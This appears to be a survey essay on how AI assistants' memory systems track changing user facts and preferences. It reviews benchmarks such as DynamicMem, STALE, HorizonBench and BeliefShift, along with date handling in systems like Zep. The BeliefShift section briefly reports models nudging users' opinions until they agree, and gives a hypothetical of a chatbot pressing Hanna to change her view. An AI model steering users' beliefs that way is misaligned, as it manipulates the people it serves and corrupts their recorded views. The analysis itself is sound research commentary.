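All six systems did worse when the conflicting statements were 20 to 25 conversations apart than when they were 5 to 10 apart. They also did worse with longer dialogues and with the planted facts about other people. Each of these conditions adds competing text, which fits the account of the lookup above. This is a concern for profiles that people use for years, where the old entry and the new remark may be much further apart.

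Small differences in the table mean little, because each user had only about 17 questions on false contradictions and 17 on conditions. One of the researchers also works at MemTensor, which appears to be the developer of MemOS, the system with the best average. The gap between LangMem's 16% and Letta's 84% on conditions is too large for either concern to matter much.

The scores on conditions are probably too high, because the question names a preference and the system has to say when it applies, for example when the user drinks coffee. An assistant usually has to do the reverse, such as choosing between coffee and milk in the evening without being told that a condition matters.

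In a false contradiction, such as two birthplaces for one person, at least one value must be wrong, but the values alone don't show which. *MemConflict* counts the earlier value as true. In a real profile, the later value may well be the user's correction of a mistake. For example, the person who asked for a more interesting occupation for a character might tell ChatGPT that they are not a creative director. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) lists such corrections as a separate type of conflict, alongside later changes and entries that hold in different contexts. A system that always kept the first value of a fixed fact would do well on this part of *MemConflict* but ignore every correction. No rule based only on the order of the entries can get both cases right, so the system needs a record of where each entry came from.

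### Fifteen months of synthetic lives

*MemConflict* asks each question as soon as the conflict has arisen, so it barely tests how well a profile holds up as history accumulates. *DynamicMem* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) was built to test this. A language model invented ten users and simulated 15 months of activity for each, from October 2023 to December 2024. The result was logs from 16 apps, such as Gmail, Amazon and Fitbit, with about 1,770 events and 2.2 million tokens per user. The memory systems therefore had to infer the profile from users' actions, whereas a chatbot would mostly work from what users told it.

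Each user has a hidden profile of attributes (such as a gym membership), habits (such as a weekly run) and preferences (such as independent films over blockbusters). The profiles change from quarter to quarter, 383 times in all, and each change has a recorded cause, such as winter or a new job.

At the end of each quarter, a memory system has access only to the logs up to that date. The model gpt-5-mini then uses what the system retrieves to fill in blanks in the user's current profile. A second model scores each blank as

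$$s=0.8\,c+0.2\cdot\frac{d}{2}$$

where $c$ is 1 if the central fact is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $d$ is 0, 1 or 2 depending on the accuracy of the details. If a walk starts at 06:30 and the answer is 06:35, then $c=1$ and $d=1$, and the score is 0.9.

All five systems became worse at reconstructing the profile between the first checkpoint and the last.

| System | How it stores new information | Fall in profile score | Fall for preferences only |
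|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | Keeps the raw logs and searches them | 4.4 points | 11.3 points |
| HippoRAG2 | Adds each statement to a graph, beside earlier ones | 6.6 points | 15.9 points |
| A-Mem | Revises linked notes | 8.9 points | 26.5 points |
| MemoryOS | Summarises logs in batches, then merges the summaries | 14.2 points | 25.2 points |
| SimpleMem | Repeatedly merges related entries | 16.7 points | 23.6 points |

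The three systems that rewrite old text lost more than the two that leave it alone. In all of them, preferences account for most of the decline. Xie and colleagues think this is because a preference shows only as a faint pattern across many choices, and unrelated logs gradually obscure it. Habits held up better in three of the systems, since a habit such as a weekly run keeps producing new evidence.

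The same memories remained about as useful for practical tasks, such as setting search filters or completing a form. Scores on these tasks rose by 1.2 to 4.9 points for four of the systems and fell by 1.5 for SimpleMem. Xie and colleagues explain that a longer history repeats many facts in different forms, and a practical task can draw on any of them. But every system scored only 5% to 10% on reminders about habits, so scores on that part of the test had little room to fall.

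### Keeping what is true and changing what is not

A falling score could mean that a system forgets old facts or that it fails to adopt new ones. Xie and colleagues measured the two separately, using retention questions about facts that have stayed the same since the first checkpoint and update questions about facts that have just changed. Both types start at the second checkpoint, because nothing can have changed before then.

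No system was best on both unchanged habits and recently changed preferences. A-Mem's score on unchanged habits rose by 5.7 points between the second checkpoint and the last, when it was the highest of any system. On preferences that had just changed, its score fell from 89% to 39%. Xie and colleagues attribute both results to how A-Mem handles notes. Each time a habit recurs, it adds a linked note confirming the habit, which makes the habit easier to find. When a preference changes, it merges the new statement into the existing note, which makes the old and new preferences harder to tell apart.

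HippoRAG2 stores the new statement beside the old one, and its score on changed preferences fell less, from 88% to 63%. The score for SimpleMem, which merges entries, fell from 89% to 47%. HippoRAG2 averaged 68% over the four checkpoints, compared with 56% to 59% for the others.

Merging can't explain all of A-Mem's decline, though. RAG doesn't rewrite anything, and its score still fell from 85% to 59%. About half of A-Mem's 50-point loss might have occurred without merging, because there was more text to search or because the later changes were harder to detect.

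These percentages are also based on few cases. The ten users had 383 changes in total over four intervals, or about 96 per interval. If preferences changed as often as everything else, only about 25 of those would be changes to preferences. With so few cases, the four-point gap between HippoRAG2 and RAG at the last checkpoint is meaningless. The 24-point gap between HippoRAG2 and A-Mem suggests a real difference, but another ten users could shrink it considerably.

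Xie and colleagues conclude that revising an entry in place suits habits and preferences, while named facts such as an employer need outright replacement. Their own results are hard to reconcile with the conclusion about preferences. On changed preferences, the two systems that kept old and new statements separate scored higher than the two whose scores fell most sharply, both of which merge such statements. It seems that a system can do better with conflicting entries than with a single entry that mixes two periods of a person's life.

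It is uncertain how far these findings apply to real people, because all the users are synthetic. A model that invents a preference and then writes logs to express it may leave clearer or fainter traces than a person would. The same small model, gpt-5-mini, answered all the questions and built the memories for every system that needed a language model to do so. A stronger model might merge notes with fewer mistakes. The scoring looks reasonably sound. The researchers checked 756 judgments by hand and agreed with 96.3% of them, although all of these came from a single user.

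Xie and colleagues also report that over 93% of failures come from what the memory system retrieves, and that a better answering model would therefore help little. This seems too confident, because they classified failures using the evidence the answering model cited. If the system retrieved the right log but the model didn't cite it, that would count as a memory failure.

### What summarising does to a preference stated once

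*DynamicMem* also gives the clearest example of a rewriting error. One simulated user preferred to learn from "in-depth, self-paced technical white papers and webinars", but the only evidence for this was a single email. With SimpleMem, the model answered the question about this preference correctly at the first three checkpoints. By the fourth, a growing cluster of logs about workshops and cooking had pushed the email out of the top results. At the fifth, the answer described only "hands-on, experiential, data-driven" learning, even though the user still liked white papers.

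This is a single case that the researchers chose to illustrate their point, but the overall scores also support that point. At the second checkpoint, SimpleMem had the best score of any system on preferences that had not changed, so it must have stored them well. By the last checkpoint, its score had fallen by about 12 points, the largest drop of any system. Xie and colleagues blame its repeated merging, which is meant to turn frequent, similar behaviour into a general summary. A preference that someone expresses once has nothing to merge with, and the summary of more frequent behaviour replaces it.

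How often a user mentions a fact is a poor guide to its importance. Hanna might mention her peanut allergy once a year and her marathon training every week. A summary that gives the most space to the most frequent topics would describe her running in detail and might omit the allergy.

A system that summarizes in batches can also lose things that happen often. MemoryOS lost about 11 points on habits that had not changed, and its score rose and fell between checkpoints. Xie and colleagues attribute this to where the batches begin and end. If the evidence for a weekly run is split across several batches, each may contain too little of it, and later merging does not reliably recombine it, so the profile may omit the run.

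Merging two entries can remove the condition that made one of them true. *FadeMem* absorbs a specific entry into a more general one and compresses details it treats as redundant. If Hanna's profile contains both "likes blunt feedback" and "likes blunt feedback on job applications", the merged entry could lose "on job applications".

Restructuring may also remove names. Xie and colleagues sampled 300 wrong answers from each system and sorted them by cause. In the four systems that restructure what they store, the evidence failed to identify the central fact, such as which gym or which work tool, in about 35% of the wrong answers, compared with 31% for RAG, which keeps the raw logs. The researchers conclude that restructuring tends to remove names. However, a four-point difference in samples of this size could be chance, so this is weaker evidence than the scores on changed preferences.

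A written profile is more vulnerable to merging than most of these systems. SimpleMem can still hold the original email somewhere, and a better search might find it. But a system must keep shortening a profile that has to fit on a page or two, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that it is hard to update only part of a summary. *From Lossy to Verified* limits the damage by giving each merged entry pointers to the evidence for both the old and new versions. A system could follow these pointers to the cover letter of 21 April and restore the missing words. Otherwise it would have only the shortened entry, "likes blunt feedback", which doesn't show that anything was removed.

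## Do language models notice that an entry is out of date?

A stale entry does little harm if the model reading the profile detects that it is stale. LightMem almost never marked an old entry for an update at write time, but it usually stored the new evidence too, so the model could still have identified at read time which was current.

Two large tests measure how often models notice that an entry is out of date. *STALE* (Chao and colleagues) covers many kinds of facts about a user, from their home city to their hobbies, while *HorizonBench* (Li and colleagues) covers only preferences.

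### Changes that the user never announces

*STALE* contains 400 invented scenarios, each with one implicit conflict. Chao and colleagues define such a conflict by two conditions:

$$m_{\text{new}}\models_{K}\neg v\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{no message after }m_{\text{old}}\text{ explicitly retracts }v$$

Here $m_{\text{old}}$ is the older message, $v$ is the belief it supports, $m_{\text{new}}$ is the later message and $K$ is common knowledge. The left-hand condition requires the later message, together with common knowledge, to rule out the belief. The right-hand condition excludes remarks such as "I no longer cycle", which would directly reveal that the belief is out of date.

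In half of the scenarios, both messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute affects another, as when a broken leg stops the user from cycling to work.

Language models wrote the messages, and at least one researcher reviewed each scenario. The researchers then placed the two messages in a history of 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens long, and checked that no other conversation affected the belief.

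Some of the conflicts are less strict than the definition suggests. In one of the paper's examples, a user who has got used to the pace of life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot after dry heat drove it indoors. This is supposed to rule out that they still live in Portland, but a long stay in Arizona would explain it just as well. The scoring partly allows for this, since a model passes the direct question if it says the old belief may no longer hold.

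### Three ways to ask about the same change

Each scenario comes with three questions, which the model answers separately. If Hanna had told the chatbot that she cycles to work and later that her leg was in a cast, the questions might look like this.

| Kind of question | Example | What a correct answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Does Hanna still cycle to work?" | Recognises that she may not |
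| Presupposes the old state | "Since Hanna cycles to work every day, can you plan her bike's maintenance?" | Challenges the premise or mentions the injury |
| Practical task | "How should I get to the office tomorrow?" | Suggests something she can do with a cast |

The next table gives the share of correct answers for some of the systems. The first figure in each cell is for changes in the same attribute, and the second is for changes that spread from another attribute.

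| System | Direct | Presupposes the old state | Practical task | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| LightMem, using GPT-4o-mini | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |

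Whether a model notices an out-of-date entry depends heavily on how the question is worded. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score of any existing model or memory system. When asked directly, it nearly always recognised a change in the same attribute, so it could find the evidence in a very long history. But when the question assumed the old state was still true, it usually accepted that assumption, doing so 86% of the time in the spreading scenarios.

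People rarely ask an assistant whether a profile entry is still true, so the practical task is closest to ordinary use. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed it in 29% to 45% of cases.

The practical scores are probably slightly too low. A smaller Gemini model graded the answers, and it agreed with human graders on 95.8% of 240 answers. In most of the disagreements, it rejected answers that people accepted, including 7 of the 42 practical answers that people considered correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and belongs to the same family as the grading model, but this family connection can't have been much of an advantage, because the grading model scored only 22.4% when it took the test itself.

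Chao and colleagues acknowledge that the test scores reflect how well a model follows instructions and searches long histories, as well as whether it notices changes. Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, scored twice as high as GPT-5.4, which is hard to explain by general ability. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, so current models may score higher.

### What LightMem retrieved and what it used

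Adding a memory system did not reliably help. Of the five existing systems tested, all using GPT-4o-mini, only LightMem did better than GPT-4o-mini alone. The comparison slightly favors GPT-4o-mini alone, because the researchers removed irrelevant conversations to make the history short enough for it.

| What happened at read time | Direct | Presupposes the old state | Practical task |
|---|---|---|---|
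| LightMem retrieved the new evidence | 77.5% | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| It ranked the old evidence first | 88.2% | 84.5% | 25.5% |
| It ranked the new evidence first | 5.2% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| The answer was wrong although the new evidence was there | 56.1% | 99.0% | 78.6% |

The direct and presupposing questions mention the old state, so a similarity search naturally ranks the old evidence first. The practical question doesn't mention it, and the old evidence ranked first in only about a quarter of cases. Yet the model answered wrongly in 78.6% of the cases where it had the new evidence, so the ranking can't be the main problem. Better retrieval wouldn't help much. If LightMem had always found the new evidence but used it no better, it would have correctly answered about 44% of the direct questions and 21% of the practical questions.

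In one scenario, a user who had lived in Seattle later mentioned setting up utilities in Austin. LightMem answered that the user had moved to Austin when asked directly, but gave Seattle advice when a request for neighbourhood resources assumed the user still lived there. The old entry was first in its search results, and the best entry about Austin was tenth.

Chao and colleagues also measured attention in two Qwen models that read the full history. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on earlier parts of a text as it processes each later part. When the models processed the conversation with the new evidence, they drew on the conversation with the old evidence hardly more than on an unrelated one beside it. When they processed the question, they drew clearly on both the old and the new evidence, and correct practical answers tended to go with more weight on the new. This suggests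 that these models don't resolve the conflict as they read, and that the outcome depends on which evidence they draw on when they process the question. The samples were small, though, and attention weights don't establish what caused an answer.

### Would doubting everything earn a high score?

Every scenario in *STALE* contains a change, so an assistant that always answered "that may no longer be true" would get every direct question right. One that challenged every premise would do equally well on the questions that presuppose the old belief. Nobody would want to use such an assistant, because someone like Hanna would have to confirm her peanut allergy every time she asked for a recipe. Without scenarios in which the old belief still holds, a high score could come either from telling stale entries from current ones or from a general readiness to doubt.

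Another objection is that a model could reasonably accept the premise of the presupposing questions. If Hanna asks for a scenic cycling route to work, she presumably knows whether her leg has healed, and her request is newer evidence than anything in the profile. In *STALE*, however, the questions refer to the user in the third person, and the researchers chose the dates so that the new state should still apply. The standard is also low, because a model can pass simply by acknowledging the new state. Gemini 3.1 Pro fails to do this in most cases, which is a real weakness even if real users would make the problem less common by mentioning what has changed.

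### From stated changes to implied ones

PersonaMem, an earlier test introduced in *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025), has 20 invented users and questions with four possible responses. It includes preferences that stayed the same, but its users mostly state their changes openly. For example, a user who loves Italian food later says that they now prefer Mediterranean food. When they mention going to an Italian restaurant, the correct response recalls the newer preference.

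The best of 15 models got about 52% right, where guessing would give 25%. On average, the models scored 62% when the response had to describe how a preference had changed, but 43% when it had to reflect the latest preference. Jiang and colleagues suggest that going through all the changes makes the task easier. The gap resembles the later result from *STALE*, in which models could often recognise a change without acting on it. All of these models are now old, however.

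Li and colleagues designed *HorizonBench* to show which mistake a model makes. It has 4,245 questions about 360 invented users, each with a six-month conversation history averaging 163,000 tokens. A preference changes only after a life event, and the conversation about that event doesn't state the new preference, although later conversations may show it. The model chooses the best of five responses. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong responses usually matches the old one.

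In one example, a restaurant owner in Philadelphia wants support after a breakup in September and responds well to stories and imagery. That autumn, her restaurant has a fire and she wins a heritage award, among other events, and the generator changes her preference to step-by-step plans. In December, she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for "a confidence jolt". The response that fits her old preference describes the debate like a scene from a film, and the correct one gives her three steps. The other responses offer reflective questions, quick tips and sympathy.

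### What the low scores mean

Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models in the main test, with 52.8%. The average was 26.3%, and ten models scored below the 20% that guessing would give.

Models can score below chance on this test because of how the researchers chose the questions. They showed 45,006 candidate questions to five models without the full history and kept only the 9.4% that all five got wrong. This removed questions that a model could answer from the wording alone, but it also left only questions where those models preferred a wrong response to the correct one. A model that ignores the history and picks the response that seems best will therefore tend to do worse than random guessing.

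When the filter required only three of the five models to be wrong, the average rose to 38.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7%. The 52.8% score therefore comes from cases selected to be difficult and is not an estimate of how often an assistant would respond well to a real user.

Models also rank very differently in *HorizonBench* than in PersonaMem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came last in PersonaMem with 26% but second in *HorizonBench* with 47.8%, while o1 scored 50% in PersonaMem and 16.0% in *HorizonBench*. The two tests use different questions and history lengths, but such a reversal would be surprising if both mainly measured the same ability to keep up with a user.

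### Do models cling to the old preference?

Unlike *STALE*, *HorizonBench* allows a comparison between preferences that changed and preferences that never did. The models averaged 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones. The gap, calculated from the unrounded scores, is 2.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.2).

All 25 models did worse on questions about changed preferences than on questions about unchanged ones, so the effect seems real, but it is small. Models got 72% of the questions about unchanged preferences wrong, and those errors cannot be due to missing a change.

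The researchers also report the distractor rate, which is the share of wrong answers that match the superseded value. If models spread their errors evenly over the four wrong responses, it would be 25%. The average was 29.2%, and every model was above 25%. To see how much clinging this implies, suppose that a share $a$ of wrong answers comes from clinging to the old value and that models spread the rest evenly. Then

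$$0.292=a+\frac{1-a}{4},\qquad a=\frac{0.292-0.25}{0.75}\approx 0.056$$

On this estimate, clinging accounts for about 6% of the wrong answers, or four in every hundred answers about changed preferences.

Even this small effect depends on which model generated the conversations and questions.

| Generator | Questions | Gap between unchanged and changed | Distractor rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 981 | 2.9 points | 38.2% |
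| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,052 | 2.8 points | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2,212 | 2.5 points | 24.6% |

The gap is similar for all three, but the distractor rate is clearly above 25% only for o3. On the questions from Gemini 3 Flash, which make up more than half of the test, there is no sign of a preference for the old value.

In some variants of the test, wrong answers matched the old value much more often. The rate was 47.7% when the user had last expressed the preference within the previous two weeks, and 54.3% with the looser filter. Li and colleagues take such results as evidence that the failure persists under different conditions. But if models chose the old value because the user had once stated it, they should do much better on unchanged preferences, where the stated value is correct. With the looser filter, they scored 40.3% on unchanged preferences and 37.9% on changed ones.

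The filter may explain part of this. It removes questions that models tend to answer correctly without the full history, but keeps those for which they tend to choose the superseded response. That response could therefore account for more than a quarter of the errors even if a model had no information about the user. A better baseline than 25% would be how often models choose it without the history.

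### What one added sentence changes

The most informative experiment in *HorizonBench* tests two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. For 200 questions about changed preferences, Li and colleagues cut the history down to the conversations expressing the old preference, the one about the life event, and any that later expressed the new preference. This reduced the median length from 117,000 tokens to 5,300. In another version, they added one sentence in which the user states the new preference outright.

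| What the model read | Astra: correct | Astra: chose old value | Argon: correct | Argon: chose old value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| Relevant conversations and the added sentence | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 35.0% | 42.0% | 31.5% |

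Removing about 95% of the text didn't help either model, so the length of the history was not the main difficulty. The added sentence raised accuracy by 22 points for Astra and 11 for Argon. Since everything else stayed the same, the models had evidently failed to infer some of the changes from the conversations.

The conclusion is firmer for Astra than for Argon. Adding an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox made almost no difference to Astra's score but raised Argon's by 4.6 points. Stating the change raised Astra's score by about 21 points more than the irrelevant sentence did, but Argon's by only 6 more.

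Argon could also infer many of the changes from the life event alone. On the 109 questions that gave no other evidence, it was right 51.4% of the time, compared with 20.2% for Astra. This difference between the models is larger than the effect of the added sentence on either.

Even with the sentence stating the new preference in plain words, Astra got 51% of the questions wrong. In a separate check, it could usually identify which preference a response expressed. Perhaps it chose responses that better suited the moment. Someone who generally likes action plans may still want sympathy on a bad day, but the test would count a sympathetic response as a mistake.

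### Why retrieval and notes did not help

Li and colleagues also replaced the full history with ten messages or exchanges selected by a search, or with the ten most recent. Every method lowered the accuracy of all five models. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40.3% and 42.8%. Some loss was likely with only ten turns out of an average of 4,300, but the searches also selected the wrong parts of the history. A keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%. The event can have little in common with the question, as with a restaurant fire and a request for confidence before a debate.

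In PersonaMem, by contrast, both retrieval and the memory system Mem0 improved the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, probably because PersonaMem's users stated their new preferences, so a search for the topic could find them. Retrieval can help when the user has stated a change, but not much when the system has to infer it.

Mem0 made almost no difference in *HorizonBench*, where GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with it and 19.3% with the full history. This is only weak evidence about Mem0, because GPT-4.1 was already scoring at about the level of chance and was one of the five models whose wrong answers were used to select the questions.

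The notes used in the experiment in the last row of the table above are the closest to a written profile. Each model read the relevant conversations and wrote up to 400 words about the user, with an instruction to record any preference that had changed and why. It then answered from these notes and the current conversation. Astra scored 5.5 points lower than when it read the conversations themselves, and Argon scored 16 points lower. Argon also chose the old value more often.

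The models wrote their notes before they saw the question, as any system that keeps a profile must. A later reader who learned from the notes that the user's restaurant had burned down would not know that she now preferred plans to stories, unless the model had already drawn that conclusion. If the model recorded the old preference and the fire as separate facts, the notes would omit the remarks that might have connected them. So even a capable reader can't be relied on to repair a profile later, because some of the evidence may be gone.

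### When the old value is the better bet

These findings depend on the recorded answers in *HorizonBench* being right. To check them, three people read the old preference and what the user had said about the life event in 60 cases, then chose among the five possible values. The majority picked the recorded new value in 86.7% of cases, and all three did in 70%. Their task was easier than the models' because they didn't have to find the relevant conversation. They were also choosing the value that described the user after the event, which may have led them to expect a change. On the 42 questions where all three agreed with the recorded answer, the 25 models averaged only 29.9%, so ambiguous answers don't explain the low scores.

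A more serious problem is that changed preferences may be overrepresented in *HorizonBench*. They are the subject of 59% of its questions, but in the human ratings only 17.5% of events produced the defined change, and the rate for any single preference was about 8%. A policy that works well on the test may therefore be wrong for real people.

Let $p$ be the probability that an event changed a particular preference, and $q$ the probability of guessing the new value correctly if it did. Choosing the new value is the better bet only if

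$$pq>1-p,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{1}{1+q}$$

With $q=0.87$, roughly the annotators' rate, $p$ must be above 53%. The 59% in the test is just high enough, but the 8% in the human data is far too low. If the system learns only that Hanna has started a new job, it should assume that she still likes blunt feedback.

The 8% is an average over ordinary planned experiences, but some events are much stronger evidence. The generator was instructed to invent a significant life event that would plausibly change the chosen preferences, and a restaurant fire is a bigger upheaval than most things people plan for the next two weeks. The right $p$ depends on the event and the preference.

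The base rate doesn't justify the average model's answers either. A model that sensibly bet on the old value would have chosen it most of the time, but on changed preferences the models chose it in roughly 22% of all their answers, the new value in 25%, and each of the other three in about 18%. The base-rate objection applies better to Astra when it read only the relevant conversations, since it then chose the old value more often than the new one.

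Base rates matter less in *STALE*, where the later remark is usually strong evidence against the old belief. For example, someone with a leg in a cast doesn't cycle to work, no matter how rarely people change their commute. Failures in *STALE* are therefore easier to count as mistakes than those in *HorizonBench*, where some "outdated" answers may be reasonable guesses about a person who hasn't said what they now want.

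### Changes of opinion

Opinions raise a further difficulty, because the assistant itself may have changed them. In *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) distinguish users who change their minds because of new evidence from those who do so because the model keeps nudging them. They call the second case "drift", though the word can also mean gradual change in a person. Their test has 2,400 series of conversations, each 10 to 50 sessions long, about health, politics, personal values and products.

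Human annotators placed the user's opinions after each session on scales from −1 to +1. When new evidence has changed the user's opinion, the test scores the model's estimate $\hat b_t$ of the current opinion $b_t$ as

$$1-\frac{\lVert\hat b_t-b_t\rVert}{\lVert b_{t-1}-b_t\rVert}$$

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. A perfect estimate scores 1, and one that stays at the old opinion scores 0. If a user's view of a treatment moves from −0.4 to 0.4 and the model puts it at 0.2, the score is $1-0.2/0.8=0.75$. This gives credit for noticing part of a change, which the multiple-choice tests can't do.

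Myakala and colleagues tested seven models and report that those that adapted most to the user were poor at resisting drift, while those that kept closer to the facts missed genuine changes of mind. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the result may not hold for newer ones. The changes of mind were also scripted, since annotators wrote 40% of the conversations and a language model generated the rest.

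How a user came to hold a new opinion affects how strong that opinion is as evidence for their profile. Suppose Hanna thinks running a marathon is good for her health, and the chatbot repeatedly suggests otherwise until she agrees. If the system records her agreement as a new opinion, the entry may reflect what the chatbot told her more than what she will think next week.

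## What do dates on entries solve?

Language models often miss a change that they have to infer from a conversation. But some entries become outdated simply because a date passes, and a program can catch those by comparing that date with the current one. This only works if the entry has the right date. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Dialogue Time* that most memory systems use the date of the conversation, although people often talk about things that happen at other times.

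### Four dates for one entry

An entry can have four dates: when the system recorded it, when it became true, when it stopped being true, and when the user last confirmed it. Suppose Hanna, who asked about bike lights in February, also asked about worn brake pads on 3 June 2026. Her entries about Lisbon and cycling would then have these dates.

| Date | Trip to Lisbon | Cycling to work | What a system can infer from it |
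|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 14 May 2026 | 17 February 2026 | How old the statement is |
| Became true | Some day in July | Unknown, but no later than 17 February | Whether the entry applied at an earlier time |
| Stopped being true | Around the end of July | Unknown | Whether the entry still applies |
| Last confirmed | 14 May | 3 June | How long there has been no new evidence |

The end date is enough to show that the Lisbon trip is no longer upcoming by 7 October, whether or not she went. The recording date alone would not show this, because a plan made in May could be for December.

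The system's latest evidence about her commute shows she was still cycling in June. This makes the entry a little more trustworthy than if the latest evidence were from February, but it doesn't show whether she still cycles.

Only the user can confirm an entry. If the system merges two of Hanna's entries on 1 October and stamps the result with that date, a remark she made in February will appear to be from October. Li and colleagues avoid this in *HorizonBench* by storing the day on which the simulated user last expressed each preference. A preference becomes eligible for a test question if the user hasn't expressed it for 30 days. A profile could also store the day a preference was last expressed, but the 30 days are an adjustable setting, not an estimate of how long preferences last.

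### Why "next Saturday" can't stay in the text

OpenAI gives the example of an entry saying that a user is planning a birthday party "for next Saturday". Suppose Hanna mentions such a party on Wednesday, 7 October 2026, and the system copies her words. A model that reads the entry on 9 November and counts from that day will date the party to 14 November. If it reads the entry a week later, it will date the party to 21 November, so it will never treat the party as past.

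The system can avoid this by working out the date of a relative phrase from the day of the message. The answering prompt in *Memory-R2* (2026) does this at read time, using the timestamp of the entry and not the time of the question. This works only if the timestamp is still attached and correct, so converting the phrase at write time is safer. When the relative phrase is in the question, as when Hanna asks what she did "last week", the system has to count back from the day she asks, as a prompt in *Memory Type Varies* (2026) requires.

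Many time phrases don't correspond to one date. On Wednesday the 7th, "next Saturday" could mean the 10th or the 17th. *MGMem* (2026) converts "yesterday" to an exact date but "last week" only to a phrase such as "the week before 10 October 2023". That seems better than what Zep, a commercial memory service, does with a year given alone, which is to turn it into midnight on 1 January. If Hanna says she moved house in 2024, a later reader would see midnight on 1 January 2024, an exact time she never gave.

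### Validity intervals and two timelines

*Time and Space* (2026) points out that a timestamp is a property of the memory, not the fact's validity interval (the period for which the fact holds). Databases usually include the interval's first moment and exclude its last, so one fact can end exactly when the next begins.

Intervals also give a more precise test for contradictions. *TOKI* (2026), a design for resolving contradictions in an assistant's memory, stores each fact as a subject, a predicate and an object, such as Hanna, commutes by, bike. If fact $i$ has the parts $s_i$, $p_i$ and $o_i$ and holds from $a_i$ until $b_i$, two facts contradict each other when

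$$s_1=s_2,\qquad p_1=p_2,\qquad o_1\neq o_2,\qquad \max(a_1,a_2)<\min(b_1,b_2)$$

Under the last condition, two entries contradict each other only if their intervals overlap. The profile can therefore keep both "commutes by bike" (until 1 September) and "commutes by train" (from 1 September).

A bitemporal database adds a second timeline. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) defines valid time as when a fact was true in the world, and transaction time as when the database stored or changed it. Suppose Hanna mentions on 7 October that she has taken the train since starting her new job on 1 September. The system closes its old record and writes two new ones.

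| Fact | True in the world | Held by the system |
|---|---|---|
| Commutes by bike | From 17 February, no known end | 17 February to 7 October |
| Commutes by bike | 17 February to 1 September | From 7 October |
| Commutes by train | From 1 September, no known end | From 7 October |

The first row explains why the assistant suggested a cycle route on 20 September, and the third gives the right answer to a question asked now about that day. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that two timelines also distinguish a fact that is out of date from one that was never true. If Hanna had never cycled to work, the system would close the first row and leave out the second.

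### How Zep closes an old entry

Zep is the best-documented memory system of this kind. Its engine, Graphiti, turns conversations into a graph in which people and things are nodes and each fact is a link between two of them (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, *Zep*, 2025). Every fact has four timestamps, a start and an end on each of two timelines.

When a message arrives, a language model extracts the facts and any dates that belong to them. Another step retrieves existing facts with related meanings, and a model checks whether the new fact contradicts any of them during the same period. If so, Zep sets the end of the old fact to the start of the new one:

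$$t_{\text{invalid}}(\text{old})\leftarrow t_{\text{valid}}(\text{new})$$

It deletes nothing, and it gives the model each retrieved fact with its date range. Each fact also keeps a link to the message it came from.

The accuracy of the intervals depends on the rules for extracting dates. For a fact in the present tense, Zep's prompt tells the model to use the time of the message as the start. If Hanna writes "I take the train to work now" on 7 October, without mentioning 1 September, Zep would record that she cycled until 7 October, five weeks too long. An earlier remark about starting the new job on 1 September couldn't correct this, because the prompt also forbids inferring dates from related events. That rule might keep the model from inventing dates, but it also means that many "became true" dates are really the dates when the facts were recorded.

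Even the Lisbon plan could have no end date. "Is planning a trip" is in the present tense, so its interval would start on 14 May, but Hanna never said when the planning would end. The reader would have to notice the word "July" in the text.

### What the Zep team measured

Rasmussen and colleagues tested Zep on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about chat histories averaging 115,000 tokens. They compared a model that read the whole history with one that read about 1,600 tokens selected by Zep.

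| Questions | GPT-4o-mini: full history | GPT-4o-mini: Zep | GPT-4o: full history | GPT-4o: Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 55.4% | 63.8% | 60.2% | 71.2% |
| Reasoning about time | 36.5% | 54.1% | 45.1% | 62.4% |
| Facts that had changed | 76.9% | 74.4% | 78.2% | 83.3% |
| Preferences from one conversation | 30.0% | 53.3% | 20.0% | 56.7% |

Zep made little difference on the questions about changed facts, which are the closest to the problem of stale entries. Of these 78 questions, GPT-4o got four more right with Zep, and GPT-4o-mini got two fewer. Rasmussen and colleagues suggest that weaker models may have trouble understanding Zep's dates.

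The team, which works for the company that sells Zep, did not test a version without dates. The largest gains were on questions about preferences from a single conversation, which hardly depend on dates, so giving the model less text to read probably produced much of the improvement.

Other groups' results are mixed. *TransMem* (2026) compared several memory systems on PersonaMem with histories of 128,000 tokens. With Qwen3.5-27B, Zep scored 70.5% on users' latest preferences, the highest of any system, while an ordinary similarity search scored 63.4%. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, Zep scored 54.3% and similarity search scored 56.6%, which is consistent with weaker models making less use of the dates.

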